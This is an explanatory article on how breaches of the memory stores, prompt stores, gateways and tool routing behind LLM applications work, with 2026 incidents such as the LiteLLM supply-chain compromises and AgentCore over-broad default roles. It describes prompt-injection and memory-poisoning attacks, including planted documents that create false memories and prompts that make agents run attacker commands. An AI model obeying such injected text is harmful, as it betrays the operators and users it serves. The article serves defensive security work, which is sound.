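# Breaches of the memory, prompt and tool-routing services behind LLM applications: how they work, how far they reach, and how to limit them

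## How an LLM application builds what the model sees

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. An LLM application, such as a customer-service chatbot, a coding assistant or the helper inside an email program, combines an LLM with ordinary software, including the databases, web services and scripts that choose what text goes in and act on the text that comes out. This software influences what the product does at least as much as the model does. An attacker who controls it has little need to trick the model with clever wording, which is the focus of much of the writing on LLM security.

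The *context* is all the text that a model receives for one request. *Context assembly* is the backend work of collecting and joining the pieces of that text. In a *backend breach*, an attacker gains the ability to change data or traffic in a service that collects these pieces, or in one that routes the model's requested actions to the tools that carry them out. The *blast radius* of a compromised service is the set of users, data and actions it can affect.

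The running example is an invented firm whose internal assistant has 40,000 users in 200 teams of 200. Each team is a *tenant*, a group whose data a shared service is supposed to keep apart from everyone else's. Each day a quarter of the users send five requests each, for a total of 50,000. The firm rents one model from an outside provider. It runs one prompt store (the database holding the assistant's standing instructions), one memory store, one document index, one gateway and twelve tools, including one that sends email. All 40,000 users share the same copy of each.

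### From the message to the finished action

Suppose someone in purchasing types, "Email Harlow Supplies our current delivery terms and ask them to confirm." The application has to do some work before it sends any of this to the model.

It starts by fetching the *system prompt*, the operator's standing instructions, which go into the context of every conversation. The firm's version might set the tone, explain when to use which tool, and forbid sending confidential files outside. System prompts tend to be long. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, a 2026 report based on monitoring data from more than a thousand customers, put them at 69% of all input tokens (the word fragments in which models take in text) in March 2026. The figure is approximate, because Datadog estimated tokens from character counts and its customers lean toward cloud-heavy companies, but it suggests that users don't write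 most of the text these models read.

The conversation so far comes next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, builds its request as a list of items, each with a role that sets how much weight it should carry. System messages rank highest, followed by developer messages, user messages and the assistant's own earlier replies. At the start of a conversation, Codex places up to four other items before the message the user typed.

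The application next adds entries from the *memory store*, a database of facts and past interactions kept for use in later conversations. Strands Agents, a software kit for building agents (LLM applications that act through tools), does this in a typical way. By default, it searches the store using the user's latest message and adds up to five entries to the prompt before the model runs. For the Harlow request, the search might return the name and email address of Harlow's contact, Dana Reyes, and a note that this user likes short emails. Strands uses the added text for a single call and never saves it in the conversation, so the transcript includes the model's answer but not the memories that shaped it.

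The document index does a similar job for the firm's files. *Retrieval* means picking the stored records most similar to a user's request, and here it returns the page of delivery terms. In the basic version, similarity is the only test, so a forged page in the same wording would rank about as high as the real one. Later steps usually don't make up for this. Chu (2026) writes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that agents treat retrieval results as reliable context, and that tool output typically enters the context with no explicit marking of how far to trust it.

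The application also has to tell the model which tools exist. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's interface combines the tool definitions, the tool settings and the operator's instructions into one system prompt, with the definitions placed before the operator's text. Whoever can edit a tool's description can therefore indirectly edit the system prompt. Anthropic tells developers that detailed descriptions are by far the most important factor in how well tools perform, so such edits can be effective. Many applications use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to models, and Bolin points out that MCP servers can change the tools they offer during a conversation.

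The finished request leaves through the *gateway*, a service that forwards requests and responses between the application and the model. Vendors also call it a router, relay or proxy. Gateways are popular because companies mix models (more than 70% of the organizations in Datadog's data use three or more), and a gateway gives them one address and one bill for all of them. But as Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, the application's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens a second one to the provider. The gateway therefore handles the prompt, the tool definitions, the model's answer and any passwords in the traffic as plain text. The application cannot tell whether the answer it gets back is the provider's or a substitute.

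For the Harlow request, the model's first output is a *tool call*, a structured instruction that names the email tool and fills in the recipient, subject and body. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application extracts these arguments, sends the email using credentials that it holds and the model does not, and appends the result to the context. It then sends the full context to the model, which either outputs another tool call or writes a closing message ("Sent, and I asked Dana to confirm").

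The *orchestrator* is the service that decides which model, agent or tool handles each step and passes results between them. In a simple application it is a short loop in the program's own code. Bolin says this loop could make hundreds of tool calls in answer to one message. In Codex, each new request normally begins with an exact copy of the previous one so that the provider can reuse earlier computation. If an attacker alters a line near the top, the model therefore receives it again on every round until the application shortens the conversation to save space.

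Last, the application may write new memories. In Strands, this is off unless the developer enables it. It then runs in the background, every five turns by default, and a model extracts facts worth keeping from the recent conversation. Microsoft warned in June 2026 security guidance that memory writes usually happen apart from the user's own interaction with the assistant, which undermines the practice of relying on a human to approve each step. If a new address for Dana Reyes is saved this way, nobody in purchasing approves it, and it appears in a later prompt as an established fact.

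Some applications can skip most of this path by using an *answer cache*. When a new question looks similar enough to an earlier one, the cache returns the earlier answer without running the model.

### A model with no memory and no way to check a signature

A model cannot check an odd instruction against its own memory of earlier requests. Its weights, the numbers fixed in training, do not change between requests, and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default, so the application sends the full conversation history every time. Developers can write the assistant's side of that history themselves, since earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude". An attacker who can edit the stored history can therefore insert promises the model never made.

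There are exceptions. Anthropic offers a test feature that keeps a conversation on its servers until five minutes after the last request. Its hosted agents can keep notes for much longer, in memory stores. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each session starts with a fresh context, and the stores carry information across sessions. Many sessions can share one store, and a session can write to it unless the developer restricts it to reading. In all these cases, a service separate from the model stores the information, and that service can be breached.

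The backend supplies everything the model sees, and the model has very little to help it notice when a passage comes from the wrong author. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. Databases do have such a boundary, which is why developers could largely solve SQL injection, the old attack of typing database commands into a web form, whereas an LLM only predicts the next token from the text so far.

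In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped passages of ordinary web text in each of the labels that mark a speaker's role, then trained a simple classifier to recognize the label from the model's internal activity. Because the wording was the same under every label, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening, using a small open-weight model from OpenAI. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning when correctly labeled, 83% with every label removed, and 85% with the whole conversation relabeled as the user's words.

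The label had little effect compared with the style. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The main attack tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may keep roles apart better.

Better models would offer only limited protection against a backend breach, though. The confusion that Ye and colleagues measured arises when text is correctly labeled but its style disguises its source. An attacker who edits the firm's prompt store can put text in any style into the system slot, where it carries the genuine system label. A model that read every label perfectly would give that text the highest authority available. It might still refuse something flagrantly harmful, but it would have no grounds for refusing a new supplier address.

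### Three places to attack from

A *message sender* can log in and send messages. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) studies this kind of attacker, a regular user who has no direct access to the memory store and is limited only by how many queries the service accepts. The attacker reaches a victim, another user of the same agent, when the agent records a memory from the attacker's conversation and later uses it in the victim's.

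A *content planter* writes something that the application will read later, such as a web page, an email or a supplier's PDF, and may have no login at all. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it for interview. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*, which means placing instructions in content the model will read, without controlling the backend. It is "indirect" when the application fetches the planted text and "direct" when the attacker types it as the user. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) describes a planted document worded to make the assistant save a false memory, which can then affect a later conversation where the attacker is absent.

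A *backend attacker* controls one of the services on the request path. Xie and colleagues analyze a malicious gateway operator who can run any code in the gateway, read and write its databases and watch all the traffic, while the provider and the model behave as intended. At the invented firm, the attacker could be anyone with a working administrator password for the prompt store. A memory store is no harder to alter for someone with the right access. In Anthropic's hosted service, developers can edit each memory directly through the programming interface or a web console, with no model involved. This lets them correct bad memories, but a thief with the same access could use it just as easily to tamper with them.

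The main practical difference is whether the attacker has to persuade the model. Attackers who send messages or plant content need the model to cooperate, or at least to make a mistake, so some of their attempts fail. This is an *attack on the model alone*, which works only through the model's inputs, training data or weights and leaves the services around it intact. A backend attacker writes the record directly. At the gateway, this attacker can also leave the model's input untouched and alter the tool call on its way back, so the model's judgment can't stop the change.

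Much of the research deliberately excludes the backend attacker. In the threat model of *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), the "adversary controls content, not code". *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) assumes that the attacker can modify neither the model nor the deployed software around it, and *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) assumes a memory infrastructure "fully resilient to out-of-band tampering". These assumptions are reasonable for measuring prompt injection, but the resulting success rates are not the odds for a backend breach. Even Chu's survey of 116 papers sorts attackers into outsiders, malicious users and those who compromise upstream components. An intruder inside the operator's own running services fits none of these neatly, although the survey lists a dishonest operator among the actors that a design should tolerate.

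A content planter can also become a backend attacker by leaking the gateway's administrator key. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* lists leaking a secret among the content planter's goals.

### Reading and changing

An intruder in any of these services can copy data or change it. Copying exposes the prompts, documents, personal facts and credentials that pass through the service or sit in storage. This is a serious data leak, but companies have long-standing procedures for it. Changing data alters what the model reads or what the tools receive. Microsoft makes this distinction for memory. It says memory needs the protection given to customer data because it holds valuable user information, and the controls appropriate to a system that can act because it also drives tool calls.

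Reading data and altering it can each lead to the other. Passive reading at a gateway yields passwords to other systems. Microsoft describes a hypothetical case in which hidden instructions in a shared document stay inactive for days, then cause the assistant to alter its own memory, after which the attacker receives every update to the user's schedule.

From here on, the main concern is intruders changing data rather than copying it. Chu's survey divides an agent into seven layers and rates integrity, the security term for data and behavior staying as their owner intended, as the main target of attacks at every layer. Changes can also do immediate harm, which leaks seldom do. Xie and colleagues note that slipping one altered shell command into a coding agent's tool call is enough to run an attacker's code on the developer's machine. At the invented firm, an intruder who copies the memory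 store learns who Harlow's contact is, while one who edits it can also choose where the next email to Harlow goes.

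## Listing who can write to the context and the tool calls

Judging what a backend breach could do starts with finding out which people and programs can already make the same changes legitimately. An attacker who steals one of those people's passwords or takes over one of the programs can make those changes too. The findings go into a write-access inventory, a table with a row for each store and service on the request path. Building one takes four steps.

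1. Follow a single request from the user's message to the finished action, and write down every store and service that handles it. Include background work, such as the job that saves new memories.
2. For each store and service, list the people, programs and keys that can change it. A key is any secret that grants access, such as a password or an access token.
3. Beside each entry, note whether a change would reach one user, one tenant or everyone.
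4. Ask what else each person, program and key can open. If an engineer can read a file that holds the prompt store's password, add that engineer to the prompt store's row. Repeat until a full pass adds nobody new.

Step 4 is the reason to record read permissions as well as write permissions, since someone with read-only access may still see a password.

### Finding the writers

The examples here come from Amazon Web Services (AWS) because several research teams have published detailed analyses of AgentCore, its platform for running agents. AWS publishes a table of AgentCore actions with an access level for each, so an assessor can find every action marked "Write", such as creating memory records in bulk, and then look up who has permission to perform them.

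The lookup has to cover both identities and resources, because AWS lets administrators attach permissions to either. An identity is a user, a group or a program's role, and a resource is something like a memory store or gateway. Someone who checks only the identities will miss the permissions on the store itself, which can even admit outsiders. AWS's *Cross-account memory access* explains how to let programs in a different AWS account write records into a memory store.

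Step 3 also takes some care, because permissions often apply to programs, not people. According to AWS's *Fine-grained access control for Memory*, the platform's ordinary permissions can limit access to one store or part of it, but they match the program that calls the store, so they can't express a rule about the person logged in to the application. If one program saves everybody's memories, its entry in the inventory should normally read "everyone", even though each user sees only their own.

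AWS also offers a layer of rules, applied at a gateway in front of the store, that does check the logged-in user. These rules don't cover bulk writes, because a bulk request carries many records and the rule engine can't examine them separately. AWS tells operators to allow or deny such requests as a whole through ordinary permissions, so each account that can write in bulk needs its own line in the list.

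Ordinary callers can also belong on the list. AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) describes a flaw in the AgentCore harness, the component that runs an agent's loop, that let anyone who could send a message also write a tool call. If the latest message in a request contained a block formatted as a tool call, the loop could run the named tool directly, without calling the model. The caller had to log in and could reach only the tools that the operator had set up on that harness.

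### The AgentCore default role

*Least privilege* means that each person or program should hold only the permissions its job requires. The inventory shows where a system departs from this principle, often because of default settings that nobody chose deliberately.

In April 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a study of one such default. AWS had released a starter toolkit that sets up an agent on AgentCore with a few commands. If the developer doesn't name a role (the set of permissions a program runs with) for the agent, the toolkit creates one. Unit 42 found that this role identified its targets with a wildcard, an asterisk that matches every resource of a given kind in the account. Any agent with the role could therefore read or alter the memory of every other agent in the account, start other agents, download any program's container image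 (a packaged copy of the program and its files), and run code in any code interpreter. Interpreters have their own roles, so an agent with few permissions could use the permissions of a more powerful interpreter.

A request to another agent's memory store still had to include the store's identifier, which ends in random characters that nobody could realistically guess. Unit 42 used the first agent's role to download the second agent's container image, which had the identifier in a text file. With the identifier, an attacker could copy the second agent's conversation history or add false entries.

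The attack starts from an agent that the attacker already controls, and Unit 42 did not count how many companies run production systems with the default role. However, Torkura (2026), in *AgentCore or AgentSore*, reproduced the attack for Mitigant, a company that sells simulated attacks. Torkura created an attacking agent and a victim agent in the same account, gave the attacker the default role, and succeeded on all four routes: images, memory, interpreters and direct calls to the other agent. The attack took under a minute. AgentCore also turned the planted memory into a lasting record, so it would carry over into later sessions.

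Unit 42 reported its findings to AWS in November 2025. AWS replied that the toolkit's automatic roles do not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system", and it added a warning to its documentation that the roles are meant for development and testing. AWS's description is fair for a prototyping tool, and customers can supply a narrower role. But the warning only helps developers who read it, and many use a starter toolkit to avoid studying permissions.

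The problem persisted after the warning. In October 2026 the security company Zenity Labs published a set of attacks on AgentCore that also relied on an over-broad default role. According to the summaries in Zenity Labs' *Security Research*, an attacker with credentials stolen from one agent could find and start others, and read, delete or tamper with their private conversations. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports Zenity's finding that AWS reduced the role's permissions some time between June and late September 2026. AWS does not consider it a vulnerability.

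Anyone copying a role from the documentation should still check each permission. The sample role for running an agent in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* allows the agent to download every container image in the account. It grants no access to memory stores, so it doesn't allow Unit 42's whole chain, but it does allow the step that exposed the identifier. The sample also lets a program obtain an access token for any user whose identifier it supplies, without proof that the user has logged in. On the same page, AWS advises customers to deny that permission in production when their application has verified login tokens. AWS's older guide to the starter toolkit, *Runtime Permissions*, shows a narrower version of the image permission that covers only the agent's own images.

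The account that installs agents needs to be treated separately from the role that runs them, because it may have to create roles, and a program that can create roles may be able to grant itself almost any permission. Parizer and Peleg, researchers at the security company Varonis, therefore recommend keeping the two sets of permissions apart.

### Eight routes through Amazon Bedrock

Unit 42 followed one chain in detail. XM Cyber, which sells software for mapping attack paths, surveyed Amazon Bedrock, the wider platform that includes AgentCore. Bedrock gives developers access to models and connects them to company data and tools. In a March 2026 article contributed to The Hacker News, XM Cyber researcher Eli Shparaga listed eight attack routes through Bedrock. Shparaga gives no user numbers, so the last column below is inferred from what each component does.

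| Permission the attacker already holds | Component affected | Users affected |
|---|---|---|
| Change the logging settings, or delete logs | Record of prompts and answers; the attacker can redirect it or erase evidence | Everyone whose requests the account logs |
| Read source files, or retrieve and decrypt stored secrets | Document sources; the attacker can copy files or steal the login to a connected service | Everyone who relies on those sources |
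| View a knowledge base's settings, with access to its credentials and network | Searchable index of documents; the attacker gains full control | Everyone whose questions draw on that index |
| Update or create agents, and add tools to them | An agent's standing instructions and tools | Every user of that agent |
| Update the code of a cloud function, or publish a shared library for it | Software that carries out tool calls | Users of every agent that calls the function |
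| Update a flow | Fixed sequence of steps, including its authorization checks | Everyone whose requests pass through the flow |
| Update or delete a guardrail | Filter for harmful content, injected instructions and personal data | Users of every application behind the filter |
| Update a managed prompt | Shared prompt template | Users of every agent or flow that calls the template |

The rows differ in how serious a tampering risk they pose. The logging and document-source routes mainly give the attacker copies of data, although a stolen login might allow changes in the connected service. On the index route, Shparaga describes an attacker who looks up a knowledge base's settings, finds the storage keys in the response, and uses them to take control of the index. An inventory should therefore include accounts that can only read settings, since that access can let an attacker rewrite documents.

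Editing a managed prompt probably gives an attacker the widest reach for the least work. Templates are stored centrally, and many agents can call the same one. Changing a template doesn't require redeploying the application, so controls on who can release code don't cover the people who can edit prompts. Shparaga's examples of malicious edits include an instruction to add a link to the attacker's website to every response. The section on shared system prompts examines a real case of exposed prompts, at McKinsey's internal assistant Lilli.

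All eight routes begin with permissions that the attacker already has, and XM Cyber has a commercial interest in making such permissions look alarming. That is little reason to doubt that the routes exist, since most of them use a permission for exactly what its name describes, but it is more reason to be cautious about how likely attackers are to use them. The list contains no evidence of how often intruders obtain these permissions, which the next section covers along with stolen gateway credentials.

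### How the list goes wrong

People usually build the inventory from the accounts they know about, so it misses the forgotten ones. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), Itamar Apelblat, head of the security company Token Security, said that 65.4% of the agentic chatbots in the company's research had never been used but still had working credentials. Business staff often create these chatbots themselves, outside the normal access review, and the connection to company data sits in a settings page behind the chat window.

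Biometric Update's *AI agents are already inside your digital infrastructure* reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82% of organizations had unknown AI agents in their systems, while 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents. Token Security commissioned the survey and sells a remedy for the problem, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The gap between the two figures is still a good reason to build the list from the platform's records of accounts and keys rather than from interviews.

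If five programs share one password, the inventory may show a single entry where there are five ways in, and cancelling access for one program breaks the other four. Token Security found that 51% of the external actions its chatbots could take used hard-coded credentials, meaning fixed keys typed into the configuration. Microsoft (2026) advises giving each agent its own identity, with a written purpose and a named person responsible for it. AWS announced a service at its December 2026 conference that gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*.

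A third mistake is to rely on a hard-to-guess identifier, such as the AgentCore memory identifier, to keep attackers out. Programs need identifiers to work, so developers put them in settings files, logs and container images, where many people can read them. One test is to fill in the inventory as though everyone knew every identifier. If that adds writers to a row, the permissions are too broad. Torkura recommends keeping identifiers out of images, but treats narrower permissions as the more important fix.

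Labels such as "read-only" also need checking. Zenity Labs reports that attackers have used a known flaw in the administration interface of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, to go from a low-privilege account to control of the whole server.

Even a correct list doesn't show how an agent will use its permissions. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, point out that an agent with permission to read email could use it to summarize meeting notes or to collect password-reset links. Fixed permissions can't allow one and block the other. They also prove that no general method can decide in advance whether an arbitrary agent will always stay within a given set of permissions, though this doesn't rule out checking a particular simple agent. The inventory therefore needs to include everything an agent's role allows, whatever the agent is for.

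### The inventory for the invented firm

Suppose the firm with 40,000 users fills in its table. It puts the names that come to mind first in the second column and uses step 4 to fill in the third column.

| Component | Obvious writers | Added by following the chains | Users one writer can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt store | 3 administrators; the deployment program | 25 engineers who can read the deployment program's password | 40,000 |
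| Memory store | Each user, for their own memories; the assistant's service account | A clean-up job left over from the pilot, with no owner | 1 through a user's own memories; 40,000 through either program |
| Document index | Each team, for its own files; the indexing program | 2 administrators of the server that runs the indexing program | 200 through a team's files; 40,000 through the program |
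| Gateway | 2 administrators who share one login | A former contractor who still knows the password | 40,000 |
| Email tool | 4 developers | All 3 people who can log in to the gateway | Up to 40,000 |

The prompt store has gone from 3 human writers to 28, although nobody gave the engineers permission to edit prompts. The email tool's list has grown because whoever controls the gateway can alter a tool call on its way back from the model. If calls to the other eleven tools also pass through the gateway, someone with the contractor's old password could alter calls to all twelve.

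Some repairs take little work. The firm can change the gateway password, give each administrator a separate login, delete the clean-up job, and move the deployment program's password to a secrets store that only that program can read. Moving the password takes the 25 engineers off the list of people who can write to the prompt store only if they need someone else's approval to change the deployment program. Otherwise an engineer could add a line of code that prints the password.

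## How attackers have reached these services

In attacks that security teams documented in 2026, intruders got in through poisoned software packages, unpatched flaws in services open to the internet, stolen credentials, and weak settings such as a default password. Some attacks combined two or more of these. The inventory lists who could tamper with each service but not how likely an outsider is to gain control of one of those accounts or programs, and these attacks give some idea of that likelihood.

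Most of the evidence concerns the open-source gateway LiteLLM. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) cites the security company Socket's figure of about 23 million LiteLLM downloads a week. That popularity attracts both attackers and the researchers who watch them, so a rival gateway's shorter record of attacks is weak evidence that it is safer.

### The March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM

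Companies usually build gateways from existing packages, which their engineers and build scripts download from public registries such as PyPI, the Python Package Index. An attacker who can publish a new version of a trusted package can run code on every machine that installs it.

On March 24, 2026, attackers did this to LiteLLM through Trivy, a free security scanner that checks software for known flaws. Thousands of projects run Trivy in their build pipelines, the automated steps that test and publish software, where it can read most of what the pipeline can read. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* traces the attack back to late February, when someone exploited a misconfigured step in Trivy's own pipeline and stole an access token. Aqua Security, which develops Trivy, disclosed the theft on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and the attackers may have seen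 some of the new ones.

On March 19, a criminal group known as TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code. Projects that used those labels received this code, which copied passwords and keys from the build machine while the scan ran and produced normal output.

LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy, a scanner that attackers had compromised. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the scanner exposed a token for publishing to PyPI. The attackers could then upload packages there directly, without going through LiteLLM's release process. LiteLLM was running every pipeline step on the same service at the time, and its maintainers later listed a shared build environment among the causes.

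The attackers uploaded LiteLLM version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC. Its malicious code was in the file that runs the gateway, so it ran when the gateway started. Thirteen minutes later they uploaded version 1.82.8, which added a file of a type that Python processes every time it starts. On a machine with this version, running any Python program would start the malware, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM.

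The malware searched for more than 50 kinds of secret, including cloud logins, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, keys for model providers and the keys administrators use to log in to servers. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. It also installed a program that checked every 50 minutes for new software from the attackers to run. On clusters managed with Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, it tried to install the same program on every server.

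A bug in the malware exposed the attack by making the malware start copies of itself until machines ran out of memory. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch was testing a coding-assistant plugin that had installed LiteLLM as a dependency, and he traced the fault to that package. Trend Micro thinks the theft could otherwise have gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

Thirteen users reported the package to PyPI, which quarantined it. LiteLLM's team replaced the maintainers' credentials, hired Mandiant to investigate and paused new releases. On March 30 it published a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt pipeline.

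Sources disagree about how long the bad releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and Trend Micro gives roughly three hours. PyPI's figure is the better measure of exposure because PyPI carried out the quarantine and breaks the time into stages. The LiteLLM maintainers' advice is still the best guide to who needs to check their systems, because it doesn't depend on the 40-minute figure. They warn anyone who installed or upgraded LiteLLM through pip between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day.

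PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, but one automated build can download a package many times, so this is not a count of victims. PyPI also estimated that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version. Most of the others specified a fixed version and so received a clean one. A better indication of the reach came in August, when the security company Hudson Rock analyzed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security.

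According to Trend Micro, TeamPCP's campaign hit a range of developers' tools, including LiteLLM, and did not specifically target AI. A company can therefore lose its gateway's secrets to attackers who have no interest in its assistant.

### The second compromise, in October

After March, LiteLLM added safeguards to its release process, including signed packages, a private repository for releases, and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. Attackers still published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on October 21, 2026.

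The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarizes LiteLLM's root-cause analysis. On May 27, someone on the team put a settings file containing the master key to an experimental agent platform in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. On October 10, an attacker used it to enter the platform and extract a GitHub token belonging to the organization's owner. With that token, the attacker changed the build process to collect two engineers' tokens as well.

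Earlier that week the team had relaxed the one-laptop rule so that two engineers could ship daily fixes. The attacker triggered the release with one stolen token and approved it with the other. (Early press coverage gives another explanation, in which the tokens came from a gateway's logs. LiteLLM (2026) has since said that parts of its first account were wrong.)

Checking the package's signature would not have helped. LiteLLM said "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" the malware, after the attacker pointed the pipeline at a copy of the code under the name Berri-AI instead of BerriAI. The signature was genuine, but it proved only that the usual pipeline had produced the package. In March the attackers had bypassed that pipeline, so checking where that month's package came from could have raised an alarm.

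The October attack also reached customers running LiteLLM's official container image, whom the March attack had missed because the image used fixed versions of its components. In October the attacker replaced the images behind popular labels such as "latest" and "main-stable". The malicious PyPI package stayed up for 1 hour 44 minutes and the malicious images for 2 hours 34 minutes. Wiz, a cloud security company, cited data showing about 49,000 downloads of the package.

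### Unpatched flaws in exposed services

Attackers also get in through mistakes in the gateway's own code. In 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added two flaws in the LiteLLM gateway to its catalog of flaws that it knows attackers have exploited.

The first, CVE-2026-42208, entered the catalog on May 8 with a deadline of May 11, according to NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database. It was an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks callers' keys, so a caller could send a database command in place of a key. CERT.UG's *LiteLLM Pre-Authentication SQL Injection* (2026), an alert from Uganda's computer emergency team, reports that one such request could extract every stored provider credential without a login. Attacks began 36 hours after the flaw became public.

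The SQL flaw affected LiteLLM versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. After the March compromise, LiteLLM had told users to pin their installation to 1.82.6 or earlier, or to move to a later release that it had verified. Both 1.82.6 and 1.83.0, the first verified release, contain the flaw. A company that followed this advice in March by installing either version, and did not update again, was therefore open to attack by the end of April. Pinning a version protects against poisoned releases, but it also delays security fixes.

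CISA added the second flaw, CVE-2026-42271, on June 8 with a deadline of June 22, according to a copy of the entry held by CIRCL (2026), Luxembourg's incident response center. LiteLLM lets users test a connection to an MCP tool server before saving it. The test ran any command the user had entered in the settings, so an attacker could use it to run a program on the gateway. The attacker needed a login, but a flaw in Starlette, the web software underneath LiteLLM, could remove that requirement in some installations. CISA's entry lists ransomware use as unknown, while Wiz reports that outside researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to attacks using both flaws.

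In August, Microsoft (2026) analyzed intrusions into three kinds of service on the request path, and thinks all three probably began at an application open to attack from outside. In the first, the intruder probably entered a LiteLLM gateway through the two flaws just described. The second victim ran RAGFlow, which retrieves documents for a model. Its server fetched a web address that the attacker had supplied, and several days later the attacker's code was running on it. Microsoft could not tell which flaw allowed the code to run. The third ran Kestra, an orchestrator for automated workflows, and a flaw probably let the intruder bypass the login and create a workflow. Kestra workflows are designed to run commands, so the intruder needed no other exploit to run them.

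Microsoft's cases show that real attackers have broken into gateways, retrieval systems and orchestrators. We can't tell from them how common such attacks are, because Microsoft chose them to illustrate a pattern and gives no total number of attacks.

### Default keys, open ports and what decoys can measure

Some attackers have logged in with default credentials instead of exploiting a flaw. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes decoy servers that the company set up to look like ordinary installations of LiteLLM, Langflow, Ollama and similar software, to record what intruders did. Attackers logged in to LiteLLM decoys that still had the default master key, "sk-1234", and asked the model to name itself. Its answer showed them which provider's account they could use.

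Attackers also tried three other ways in on Wiz's decoys:

- An error in LiteLLM's MCP gateway, which Wiz itself had discovered earlier in the year, meant that a failed login check gave the caller unrestricted access. Attackers sent the single letter "x" as their key.
- The connection-test flaw let them install a program that mines cryptocurrency. They sent a convincing reply back to the test, so the connection appeared to work, and hid the output of their commands in the description of a fake tool.
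- On agent frameworks such as LangChain and Flowise, they sent prompts meant to make the agent run a command that contacted the attacker's server. A contact proved that the agent had obeyed. In the successful sessions they went on to install a miner.

The last of these lets someone who sends the model a message take control of the backend server. Wiz did not capture the prompts, but inferred their likely wording from the commands that ran.

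Wiz's decoys show which methods attackers use against AI services on the open internet, and that some intruders know the software well. One group read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory because no file on the disk contained it. Wiz does not say how many attacks it recorded, and even a count would not give a real company's odds of being attacked, because decoys have no employees whose passwords can leak and no former contractors. Decoys are also deliberately exposed to the internet, so they can't measure the risk to a gateway inside a company's network. They have no customers whose answers would be worth changing, so they are a poor way to detect tampering with prompts or memories.

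SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) describes a real company's cloud server, named "LiteLLM-Proxy", that was mining cryptocurrency on June 12. It is unclear how the intruder got in. The server accepted remote logins from anywhere on the internet, and the security company Darktrace saw many short connection attempts that looked like password guessing. Without logs from the server itself, Darktrace could not prove that any guess had worked. It also found no evidence connecting the break-in to LiteLLM's published flaws. The next day, someone using another of the server owner's accounts from an IP address in Vietnam tried and failed to list and call Bedrock models. Darktrace did not find enough evidence to connect the two events.

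### What intruders did with their access

Nearly every documented intruder wanted credentials, computing power or both. In Microsoft's LiteLLM case, the attacker read the gateway's startup settings, which held provider keys, the master key and the database address with its password, then used that address to copy the tables of models and customer keys. The attacker also deleted other criminals' scheduled mining jobs, prepared the server for mining, and added a login key for later visits. The Kestra intruder read settings from neighboring containers before starting a miner. After the October release of LiteLLM, according to The Vanguard USA, the attacker took about four and a half hours to start testing which AI models the stolen AWS credentials could reach. Criminals can run models on such accounts and leave the owner with the bill, a practice called *LLMjacking*.

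The RAGFlow intruder came closest to tampering with the application. They added code to RAGFlow's startup files that sent them a copy of each new provider key a customer entered, and the changes could survive a restart. RAGFlow supplies text to a model, but Microsoft's account describes the changes only as a way of stealing keys.

No published account of these incidents describes an outsider changing a system prompt, a stored memory, a retrieved document or a tool call, though several of the intruders probably could have. A gateway needs to write to its own database, so the connection details stolen in Microsoft's case would normally let an attacker change data as well as copy it. *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the SQL flaw in LiteLLM also allowed attackers to read and potentially modify the database. Outside these incidents, a flaw in McKinsey's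 assistant Lilli exposed stored prompts (see the next section), and a test of 428 routers checked for tampering by the routers themselves (see the section on gateways).

Criminals who steal keys or mine cryptocurrency get paid quickly and can use the same method everywhere. Changing a company's supplier emails takes knowledge of that company, so it is plausible that few have tried. Mining is also easier to detect, because a miner uses a lot of processing power and keeps contacting a mining pool, which is how Darktrace noticed one. Someone who edits one sentence of a prompt with a valid password leaves no strange program running and no unusual traffic. The public record probably undercounts this kind of tampering, though nobody has the data to say by how much.

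### The routes applied to the invented firm

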